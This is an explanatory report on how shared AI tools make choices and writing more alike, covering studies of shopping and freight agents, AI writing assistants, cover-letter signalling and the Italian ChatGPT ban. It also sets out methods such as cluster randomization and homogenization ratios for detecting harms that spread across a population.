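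All three models preferred the top row in the main experiment. By the study's estimates, Claude would pick a product there 3.4 times as often as an identical product directly below. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini. A human shopper may also pick the first acceptable product on the page, but when millions of people use one model, the same bias affects all their choices.

Allouah and colleagues didn't compare the agents with human shoppers, so their study doesn't show how much variety would disappear. Their prompt also gave the agents no information about the buyer. When the researchers specified a budget, color or brand, the newest models almost always followed the instruction, so people who say what they want should end up with more varied purchases. The researchers also found a small direct loss to buyers: GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical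 products about 9 percent of the time when the price difference was small. All of these models are more than a year old, and a single update changed market shares considerably, so today's models would probably produce different ones.

### Can agents differ when it pays to?

Agents that agree by default might still spread out if agreeing cost them something. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this with 301 people and 16 language models. Each had to answer 12 simple requests, such as to name a city or a color. One group could give any valid answer. Another earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third for giving a different one. People had other people as partners, and each model had a copy of itself. The table gives the share of pairs whose answers matched:

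| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer will do | 14% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

The reward for differing cut the models' matches by more than half, but they still matched almost seven times as often as people did. The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy, which is to choose something obscure. But two copies of a model can both avoid Paris and then choose the same obscure town, while people have different hometowns and memories to draw on.

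Choosing at random from a long list would mostly solve the problem, and the models did better when the researchers told them to write out a list first and do this. When the goal was to give different answers, Gemma 3 still matched 93 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Pairing different models reduced agreement, but when any answer would do, they still matched in 36 percent of cases, well above the human rate. The researchers collected the answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better.

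The loss here is a missed reward in a game, but Ballestero and colleagues also give a hiring example. If one firm's AI agent reads résumés and another's reads equally informative cover letters, 73 percent of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69 percent if both agents read the same documents.

### A freight market run by agents

In most markets, agents that all want the same thing can't all have it. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market in which 50 AI agents each had to find a trucking company for one load a day, choosing among 20 companies for 30 days. Each agent ranked three companies, and the load went to the first one with room. Companies that turned loads away raised their prices, and those with empty trucks lowered them. Customers' ratings built up as the companies made deliveries.

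The agents mostly chose the same few companies from the first day. In the standard version of the market, the three most popular companies received 79 percent of first choices on average, and the top company received up to 37 of 50. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the same company most often when given the same set of companies. In the set the researchers describe in most detail, that company was the cheapest of the highly reliable ones, so human customers might well have chosen it too, but the study had no human group for comparison.

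No company could carry more than 70 tons a day, about four average loads, so most customers who wanted the favorite had to go elsewhere, including to new companies that had no ratings yet. In one run, the favorite's price hit the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74 percent to about 12 percent. By the end of the month, the top three companies' share of recent first choices had settled at around 42 percent, compared with 18 percent if the agents had chosen at random.

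Ezaki and colleagues separated the effects of capacity, prices and ratings by varying them. When prices adjusted more slowly, the favorite kept its lead for longer but ended up with about the same share, so limited capacity was the main reason demand spread out. Market concentration didn't detectably change when the agents saw fixed ratings or each company's true reliability instead of live ratings. With only ten runs of each kind, the study could have missed a modest effect. Reliability also had no effect on whether a load arrived, so ratings might matter more in a real market.

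The number of companies on each agent's list mattered more. With OpenAI's model, concentration stayed low when each agent saw ten or fewer randomly selected companies, and rose steeply when agents saw more. Much of this is mechanical, because agents can't all pick the same company if most of them don't see it. But with Anthropic's model, concentration stayed low even when every agent saw all 20.

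This is the only agent market here with an estimate of users' losses, and the estimate comes from a simulation. Over the month, the average price shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units, and their surplus (the value of the service minus its price) fell by half. Some of the price increase might have happened even with more varied customers. A better test is a version in which agents could see each company's remaining capacity. In that version, the initial rush to the favorite was much smaller, almost every load was matched with a truck, and the shippers' surplus was about twice as high as in the standard version.

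The remaining differences among the agents also helped shippers get trucks. When the researchers replaced the AI models with one fixed formula that ranked the companies identically for every shipper, only 23 percent of loads got a truck, compared with about 90 percent with the AI agents.

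## Do AI writing assistants make people's texts and ideas more alike?

On average, AI writing assistants make people's texts and ideas slightly more alike. The size of the effect depends on the task, and in one large experiment AI ideas made a group's ideas more varied. There is little evidence so far that readers lose anything. The clearest loss is in job applications, where employers can now learn much less about an applicant from a well-written cover letter.

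### Better stories that resemble one another

Later studies followed the pattern of Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Of these, 95 worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Almost nine in ten of those who could ask for an idea did so. Another 600 people rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had received help.

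| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" here means how well a story suits its audience and how likely it is to become a publishable book. The gains are modest, since 8.1 percent is about 0.3 points on a nine-point scale. They went mostly to people who had scored low on a short creativity test, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing. The low scorers' stories became up to 11 percent more novel and 27 percent better written.

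Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with software that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a score of 100 means two lists point in exactly the same direction. The scores of the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so an increase of 0.87 is about 11 percent of that range. A reader comparing two of the stories would probably not notice it.

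Each story can improve while the stories become more alike, because a plot that is new to one writer may not be new to the group. Suppose ten writers each have a different plot that readers would rate 4 out of 9. A chatbot offers each writer one of three plots that readers would rate 5. If all ten accept, the average rating rises from 4 to 5, but the number of different plots falls from ten to three.

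Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which writers keep using AI because it improves their own stories, while stories in general become less distinctive. Their experiment supports the first part better than the second. Each rater read only six stories, drawn from all three groups, so the experiment didn't test whether people tire of similar stories after reading fifty. The writers also couldn't change the request sent to GPT-4. People who describe what they want in their own words would probably get more varied ideas.

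### The average across 19 studies

The best overall estimate comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which combines 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who worked with AI to people who worked without it. The researchers' conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that similarity was higher with AI by an average of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would be higher than a random score from the other group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI had no effect.

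According to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and weaker for very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so people may rely more on the predictable ones that the AI suggests.

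De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. In a few studies, people who had used AI then did a new task without it, and their ideas were still more alike than those of people who had never had AI help. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, writers may not be able to escape crowding by giving up AI, as they can in Azad and Baten's model.

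The benefit to individuals seems larger. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, estimates that AI help improves people's creative work by 0.54 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.27 to 0.81. Studies that found no benefit may have gone unpublished, which would make this estimate too high. Subtracting 0.334 from 0.54 also wouldn't give a net benefit, because 0.54 is about the quality of each person's work and 0.334 is about how much people's work overlaps.

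Most of these experiments compare a group in which everyone can use AI with a group in which nobody can. Real populations are somewhere in between. If uptake is u, the share of pairs of writers who both use AI is u², which is 9 percent at 30 percent uptake and 64 percent at 80 percent. The average similarity of a population's texts may therefore rise slowly at first and faster as uptake grows. This is a rough guide, because AI can also move a user's text closer to the texts of people who don't use it.

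### More varied words, less varied ideas

Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, studied personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The applications went to four US universities, according to an earlier version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*. Essays written after the release used more varied words than earlier ones, but the sentences within each essay were more alike in meaning, and so were the essays of different applicants.

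A chatbot has a large vocabulary, so it can make the wording of essays more varied even as their ideas become more alike. Two applicants who would each have written "I learned to work hard" might, with a chatbot's help, write "adversity taught me perseverance" and "setbacks built my resilience" instead. Their essays would share fewer words but make the same point. A researcher who counted only distinct words would conclude that the essays had become more diverse.

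A comparison over time can't prove that AI caused the change. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, which may have led some applicants to choose different topics. That possibility matters because the trends were strongest among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities.

Three controlled experiments greatly strengthen the evidence that AI is the cause. Using AI again made word choice more varied and ideas less varied, including among people from the original group of applicants. Varied words and varied ideas tend to go together in human writing, but this link was weaker or reversed in AI writing.

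Readers rated the essays written after ChatGPT's release as more creative, even when they considered many essays together, because the richer vocabulary affected their ratings more than the shared ideas did. So an admissions officer looking for original thinkers may now pick the wrong applicants.

The gap is easier to see in essays written entirely by a chatbot. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev used 2,200 admissions essays to measure how many new ideas each additional essay adds to a collection. A human essay added more new ideas than a GPT-4 essay, and the difference grew as the collection did.

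### A narrower range of styles

Many people write their own text and ask AI only to polish it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues tested how this affects style. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning hardly changed, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent (about 11 to 29 percent in standard deviation). But Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied when it was told to correct grammar.

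The researchers also looked for the same trend in almost 780,000 real stories, local news articles and abstracts. In all three, variance declined after ChatGPT's release. It had already been declining in the abstracts, but the decline became almost three times as steep. A higher share of AI-written text predicted a later fall in variance in the abstracts and stories, but not in the news articles. The result for stories is weak evidence, because the statistical test used 20 months of earlier data to predict each month, and there were only 83 months in total.

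Style contains clues about the author. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess people's traits from texts they had written themselves, then gave the programs AI-polished versions. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The last column is a calculation from the others and shows how much of the programs' advantage over random guessing disappeared:

| Trait | Original text | Polished text | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
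|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The programs weren't much better than chance to begin with, so polishing removed more than a third of their advantage over chance for every trait, even though the average drop was only about 6 or 7 points. Some of the loss may come from the test itself, because the programs were trained only on unpolished texts. Programs trained on polished texts might detect other clues.

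According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, people who scored high on neuroticism still used more negative words after AI had polished their texts, but the link between pronoun use and extraversion weakened.

The polished texts also weren't neutral in style. The programs more often guessed that a polished text's author was older, male or a Democrat, even when this was wrong.

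### When the suggestions are pizza and Christmas

AI can make one group's writing more like another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model often suggested pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

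Indian and American essays on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Essays within each country also became more alike with AI.

Agarwal and colleagues compared each country's AI-assisted essays with the other's unassisted essays. AI moved Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations toward Americans' unassisted style, but moved American essays only 0.12 standard deviations toward Indians' unassisted style. Some Indian participants also described their own food and festivals as a foreigner might.

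These differences are small and less certain than the statistical tests suggest. The baseline of 0.48 comes from 2,784 pairs of essays written by only 53 people, so the pairs aren't independent. The setup may also have encouraged people to accept suggestions, since they were doing paid online work and each essay had to be at least 50 words.

Indian participants finished 35 percent faster with AI suggestions, and Americans 30 percent faster. But about half the text of the Indian essays came from the model, compared with 42 percent for the Americans. Indians also gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and they corrected suggestions in slightly more of their essays.

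### Why switching models helps little

Writers may produce similar texts even if they use different chatbots, because Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models give similar answers. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model even wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

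The most famous example is a request for a metaphor about time. Most models produced "time is a river," and a smaller group produced "time is a weaver."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that scores like these exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief have a similarity of about 0.7.

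Some of the convergence remains after this correction. In the original study, 61 percent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8 with a setting meant to make answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues found that only 20 to 32 percent of pairs that express different ideas had a similarity above 0.8.

They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. Of the 617 answers that contained a single metaphor, 85 percent used a river. So if two writers each ask for one metaphor, both will get a river about 72 percent of the time (0.85²), and using different models makes little difference. Answers about time were unusually uniform, though. Across all 12 topics tested, the most common idea averaged 48 percent of the answers that could be sorted by idea, so two writers would both get it roughly a quarter of the time.

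People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might do the same, but neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave the same creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The typical model did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the models' answers as a group varied much less than the people's. Ballestero and colleagues' matching game supports the same conclusion.

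Jiang and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data, including text written by other models, but companies keep the details of their training data secret. In *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still resembled one another and focused heavily on digital technology.

### When AI ideas add variety

AI can also make a group's ideas more varied. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 800 people from over 40 countries in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. Participants saw a few example ideas for new uses of everyday objects, then added one of their own. Later participants in the same group saw some of these ideas as examples. In some groups all the examples came from people, while in others a few or many came from ChatGPT.

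The groups that saw many AI ideas ended up with more varied ideas than the groups that saw only human ones. The individual ideas were no more creative. Seeing only a few AI ideas made no clear difference.

This is almost the opposite of what Doshi and Hauser found, but their writers without AI worked alone, so they couldn't influence one another. In the newer experiment, people without AI saw one another's ideas, which can also make a group converge. AI added ideas from outside the group. Whether AI narrows a group's ideas therefore depends partly on where people would otherwise get them. A screenwriter who would have copied last year's hit may write something less common after asking a chatbot.

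Listing uses for objects is also the kind of open task for which de Rooij and Biskjaer found weaker effects.

### What employers learned from cover letters

Employers used to learn something about candidates from a tailored cover letter, because writing one took time. In a theory that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, such an effort is a useful signal if it is easier for good candidates than for bad ones. Suppose 100 people apply and half of them are good candidates. If 40 of the good candidates and 10 of the others write a tailored letter, an employer who picks someone with such a letter has an 80 percent chance of getting a good candidate. If AI writes a tailored letter for everyone, the chance falls to 50 percent.

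*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found this pattern on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. Before AI writing tools became common, a programmer whose application was one standard deviation more tailored to the job had the same hiring advantage as one who bid $26 less. This was sizable, since most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailored applications also predicted who would complete the job successfully. After the tools became common, employers valued tailored applications much less, and they no longer predicted success.

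*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the effect of an AI writing tool that the site introduced in April 2023, using data on more than five million applications. The tool made letters much more tailored, especially for people who had previously written the least tailored ones. The correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer replied fell by 52 percent.

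Employers couldn't tell which letters came from AI, so people who still wrote their own also got less credit for the effort. This externality is the best evidence in this area that AI users' choices affect people who don't use AI.

The harm to hiring is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from cover letters. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, partly because nobody had to spend time on letters.

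In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs during the first five months. Employers instead gave more weight to workers' reputation on the site, and the correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22 percent. This may have protected employers from bad hires, but it makes getting a first job harder for newcomers.

Employers may also value human writing more when they can recognize it. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters but didn't get them more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that recruiters cared little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more.

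The cover-letter problem doesn't require a shared model. If every applicant had a different AI that wrote equally good letters, employers would still learn nothing from the letters, so more variety among chatbots would not make them informative again.

### Fewer topics in science

Researchers have measured a narrowing of topics in science, although writing assistants are probably not the main cause. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics than other research, and scientists who later built on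 it engaged less with one another's work.

Most of the AI in this study analyzed data or made predictions, and much of it was older than ChatGPT. These tools work best where there is already a lot of data, so scientists who use them tend to move toward the same well-studied problems. That may be a sensible choice for each scientist.

The study can't show that AI caused all of the difference in careers, because ambitious scientists and well-funded laboratories may have adopted AI first. It also doesn't show that science lost important discoveries. If scientists publish more papers with AI, they may learn more in total despite covering slightly fewer topics. The loss would be serious if the neglected topics later turned out to matter, which nobody can know yet.

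### Feared losses and the benefits of a standard style

Many of the larger worries go beyond what anyone has measured. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) fear that people who rely on the same models will come to reason alike and become worse at solving problems together. They also describe a feedback loop in which people pick up the models' habits and then write the text that trains the next models. The experiments on stories and essays show that AI can make people's output more alike, but don't test whether this makes a society worse at solving problems.

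Writing assistants could also hide early signs of Alzheimer's disease. People in the early stages may leave out small words, repeat themselves or make more spelling mistakes, and an assistant would correct many of these errors. This worry is plausible, but the experiments on polished texts tested for traits like age and personality, not dementia. Doctors can also ask patients to write or speak without help.

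The same loss of clues can benefit writers. If software can't work out someone's politics or age from a text, governments and companies will find it harder to profile them. A standard style can also protect people who write in a nonstandard dialect from prejudice. An applicant whose written English sounds foreign may get a fairer reading after AI has polished it.

A shared style also makes communication easier. A patient who takes three medicines is better off if all three leaflets explain the dose in the same way, though readers of a novel may want a new voice.

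## How can a harm that no single user sees be detected?

The best way to detect such a harm is an experiment that compares whole groups of people with different levels of uptake. Comparing individual users with non-users can miss the harm, because it may fall on both. Where researchers can't run such an experiment, they can track how much people's choices overlap as a tool spreads, provided that someone measured the overlap beforehand. With embryo selection, confirming an increase in a disease could take decades.

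### Why ordinary tests miss it

Companies usually test a tool by giving it to a random half of the people in a trial and comparing them with the other half. This works for headache pills because one person's pill doesn't affect another person's headache. But when applicants polish their cover letters with AI, employers also trust everyone else's letters less. Interference is the statistical term for one person's use of a tool changing another person's result. If the harm reaches both halves equally, it cancels out when researchers compare them.

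In the earlier model, each user gains 10 and causes a harm of 15 that everyone shares. At half uptake, users are 2.5 better off than if the tool didn't exist, and non-users are 7.5 worse off. A trial comparing the two groups would find a benefit of 10, although the average person has lost 2.5. It would find the same benefit at any other uptake. A company that trusted this result would give the tool to everyone, and everyone would then be 5 worse off.

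A trial can also find no difference at all. In the example with the highway and the side road, drivers with the navigation app kept switching until both roads took 25 minutes. Trips then took equally long with and without the app, but 500 drivers lost 5 minutes every morning.

Variety is even harder to test because it exists only across a group. Readers can rate a single story, but to measure variety, researchers have to compare collections, such as all the stories from a class that used a chatbot and all the stories from a class that didn't.

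### Randomizing whole groups

Researchers can get around interference by randomizing whole groups that interact little with one another, such as towns or separate job markets. If everyone in one town uses the tool and nobody in another does, the difference between the towns' averages includes the harm that users cause each other. In the model, that difference is −5, the true effect.

They learn more if they also vary uptake between towns. Suppose they offer the tool to a random 25 percent of people in some towns, 75 percent in others and nobody in the rest. In the model, non-users in the 25 percent towns would be 3.75 worse off than people in the towns without the tool, and non-users in the 75 percent towns would be 11.25 worse off. Since these people did not use the tool, the loss must come from their neighbors' use of it.

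Bruno Crépon and colleagues published an experiment like this in 2013. It tested a French program that helped young, educated people look for work. In each of 235 local job markets, they randomly assigned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers to the program. Those assigned to it were more likely to find a stable job than those who weren't, but the gain soon faded, and part of it came at the expense of other job seekers in the same places. In an ordinary trial, these displaced job seekers would have been in the comparison group, and their losses would have made the program look more effective than it was.

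Such experiments need many groups, because people in the same town resemble one another. If each group has m people and a share ρ of the variation in the outcome lies between groups, researchers have to divide the number of people by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 40 towns of 1,000 people and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is about 21, so the 40,000 participants provide only as much information as about 1,900 independent ones. Adding towns increases precision much more than adding people to the same towns.

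A company can also switch a whole city back and forth between two versions of a tool, as Google did when it changed its driving directions on some days and not on others. This works for traffic because one day's congestion clears before the next. It would work badly for hiring, because employers who have stopped trusting cover letters won't start again whenever the tool is switched off. The effects of some tools also can't be confined to one city. People in a town without chatbots would still read text written by chatbots, because people everywhere read the same websites.

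### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority accidentally created something close to a group experiment when it blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023 and lifted the ban about four weeks later. Researchers could compare how Italians' work changed with how work changed in countries that kept the chatbot. For example, if Italian output had fallen by 5 percent while French output rose by 2 percent, they would estimate the ban's effect at −7 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the ban, output would have changed by the same percentage in both countries.

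Two teams used it to study programmers who share their code on the website GitHub, with conflicting results. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four workdays before the ban and the four after. It found no overall effect on experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced Italians were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days of the ban. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had reported that Italian output fell by about half for two days and then recovered as people found ways around the block.

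*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When access returned, code reviews, bug reports and discussions rose by 9.6 percent. This is some evidence against the worry that chatbots reduce public knowledge. Questions on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT's release, but programmers on GitHub seem to have shared more in public when they had it.

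The longer study is probably the better guide, since a programmer may need more than four days to finish anything. But neither team observed people who had no access to AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that GitHub's AI assistant, Claude and Google's Bard all kept working in Italy, and that programmers could get around the ban with a virtual private network. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such switching and concluded that it hardly affected their results.

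The finding closest to a population-level side effect comes from the stock market. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares also widened. Everyone who trades pays for a wider gap, including people who have never used a chatbot, so wide use of a shared tool seems to have benefited non-users.

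In an early working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the same team (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the ban than less exposed ones. That is a very large effect for a four-week ban on a four-month-old product, so something else may have hurt those firms at the same time.

This problem affects all the ban studies. The regulator banned ChatGPT in only one country, so even with a sample of 88,022 programmers, anything else that happened in Italy that April can look like an effect of the ban. Italians also work on projects with French and Portuguese programmers, so the ban may have changed the comparison group too.

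None of these teams measured whether Italians' texts became more varied while the chatbot was gone. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) uses the ban to study how many reviews people wrote. Someone could still compare the average similarity of Italian reviews in March, April and May 2023 with that of French ones. The four-week ban would be long enough to show whether the chatbot directly makes reviews alike, but too short to show slow changes such as a loss of writing skill.

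A staggered launch, in which a company releases a tool in one place after another, gives researchers more than one comparison, but some can mislead if the harm grows over time. Suppose a tool does 1 unit of harm in its first year and 3 in its second. City A gets it in year one and city B in year two. Between those years, harm rises by 2 units in A and 1 in B. A researcher who compared B with A would conclude that the tool had reduced harm in B by 1 unit. Comparing B only with places that don't have the tool yet avoids this mistake.

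### Counting the options people really use

To detect a loss of variety, researchers need a number for it. The simplest is the effective number of options:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If people divide their choices equally among four options, each share is 0.25, the sum of squared shares is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and the effective number is 1 / 0.25 = 4. If the shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the sum is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52 and the effective number is 1.9. All four options are still for sale, but people's choices are about as concentrated as if there were two equally popular ones. The sum of squared shares is also the chance that two randomly chosen purchases are the same, which is the measure of concentration used in the Netflix experiment.

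This number can stay the same even when people's listening becomes homogenized. When the recommender gave Ana, Ben and Carla the same mix of jazz, metal and folk, each genre still made up a third of all listening, so the effective number stayed at 3. To see the change, one has to compare people. The chance that a random song Ana played and a random song Ben played were from the same genre rose from zero to one in three.

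For texts, the usual measure is average pairwise similarity. Software gives every pair of texts a similarity score, and the researcher takes the mean. Three stories form three pairs, and if these score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.5. A hundred stories form 4,950 pairs. Like the pairs of Indian and American essays, these pairs aren't independent.

The average can also hide what kind of similarity there is. Suppose a hundred writers use only ten plots, ten writers to a plot. Two stories with the same plot score 1 for similarity, and two with different plots score 0.4. Only 450 of the 4,950 pairs share a plot, so the average is about 0.45. A hundred stories with different plots that are all slightly alike could have the same average. A reader would easily tell the two collections apart, so it's worth counting the plots as well.

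### Rejected by everyone

For decisions about people, the matching question is how often the same person fails everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* proposed a measure for this, the homogenization ratio:

homogenization ratio = observed share who fail everywhere / share expected if decisions were independent

Suppose three firms each reject 20 percent of the same pool of applicants. If their decisions were independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of applicants would be rejected by all three. If 6 percent are in fact rejected by all three, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 7.5. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

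Real differences in merit also raise the ratio. Suppose a fifth of applicants are poorly qualified, and each firm, using its own recruiters, rejects 68 percent of these and 8 percent of the others. Each firm still rejects 20 percent overall, but about 6.3 percent of applicants are rejected by all three, which makes the ratio 7.9 although the firms share nothing. *Picking on the Same Person* gives the example of aspiring lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam, whom every law firm should reject.

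The ratio also depends on how common rejection is. When three firms each reject 20 percent of applicants, its maximum is 25, reached when they all reject the same people. When they each reject half, the maximum is 4. A drop from 7.5 to 3.5 could therefore mean that the firms became stricter rather than that their decisions became more independent.

Where the right answer is known, auditors can separate the effect of merit from the effect of shared tools by counting only mistakes. In one experiment, *Picking on the Same Person* trained sets of models on credit and census records to predict things like income and health insurance. In some sets, the models all learned from the same people's records, and in others, each model learned from different people's records. The models that shared records generally made mistakes about more of the same people, but an audit of accuracy alone would have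 missed this because the error rates were nearly identical.

Sharing parts didn't always have this effect. In a test on celebrity photos, models built on one large shared model failed on the same faces less often than models trained separately from scratch. The large model had learned from many more images, which may have kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the smaller photo collection.

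Researchers can also adjust for how hard each case is, but this can hide the overlap they are looking for. Jo and two co-authors examined the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 test questions. After they adjusted for difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared. But they had estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models got wrong because of a shared blind spot would be counted as hard.

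In an analysis of only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated to one another. The correlation reappeared with the addition of models from other companies, which got some of the same questions right. A flexible enough adjustment can provably explain away any amount of agreement. For hiring, this suggests that a study needs some judgments from outside the vendor's own models, such as those of human recruiters who see the same applications.

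### Better systems that fail the same people

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for shared failures in commercial AI services from 2020 to 2022. The services recognized spoken commands, judged emotions from faces or decided whether a text was positive. For each task, the study compared three companies' systems on the same datasets, 11 in total across the three tasks.

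On one set of spoken digits, the systems of Microsoft, IBM and Google failed on 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent of the recordings. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7 percent of the recordings. They failed together on 12.9 percent, which is 4.9 times as often. On an easier set of 30,000 recordings, the error rates were only 1.5, 1.5 and 4.3 percent, and all three systems failed on 0.2 percent. That is about 200 times the rate expected from independent mistakes, but it amounts to only some 60 recordings. Because the ratio can be very large even when few people are affected, it makes sense to report the number of people alongside it.

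When one system improved, 27 percent of the cases it could have fixed were ones that both of its rivals also got wrong, but only about 10 percent of its actual improvements were on those cases. Amazon's error rate on one set of Chinese reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points in a year, but the number of reviews that all three systems misjudged did not change. Amazon's system began to judge 78 of those reviews correctly, but it also began to misjudge 78 others that both rivals got wrong.

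These services are old. Hard cases would also produce the same pattern without any shared technology. For example, if a dataset contains a wrong label, every good system will "fail" on it and no update will help. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain the overlap if about a quarter of the cases were 3.5 times as hard as average. They consider that assumption extreme, and they easily labeled a sample of the failed faces themselves. But they found more failures on faces that human judges disagreed about, so difficulty explains part of the overlap.

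People's judgments can overlap too. On 656 photos of skin lesions, two dermatologists were both right or both wrong even more often, relative to chance, than two AI models were. The models' overlap was greatest for patients with the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' overlap didn't vary with skin color.

### Counting suspicious words

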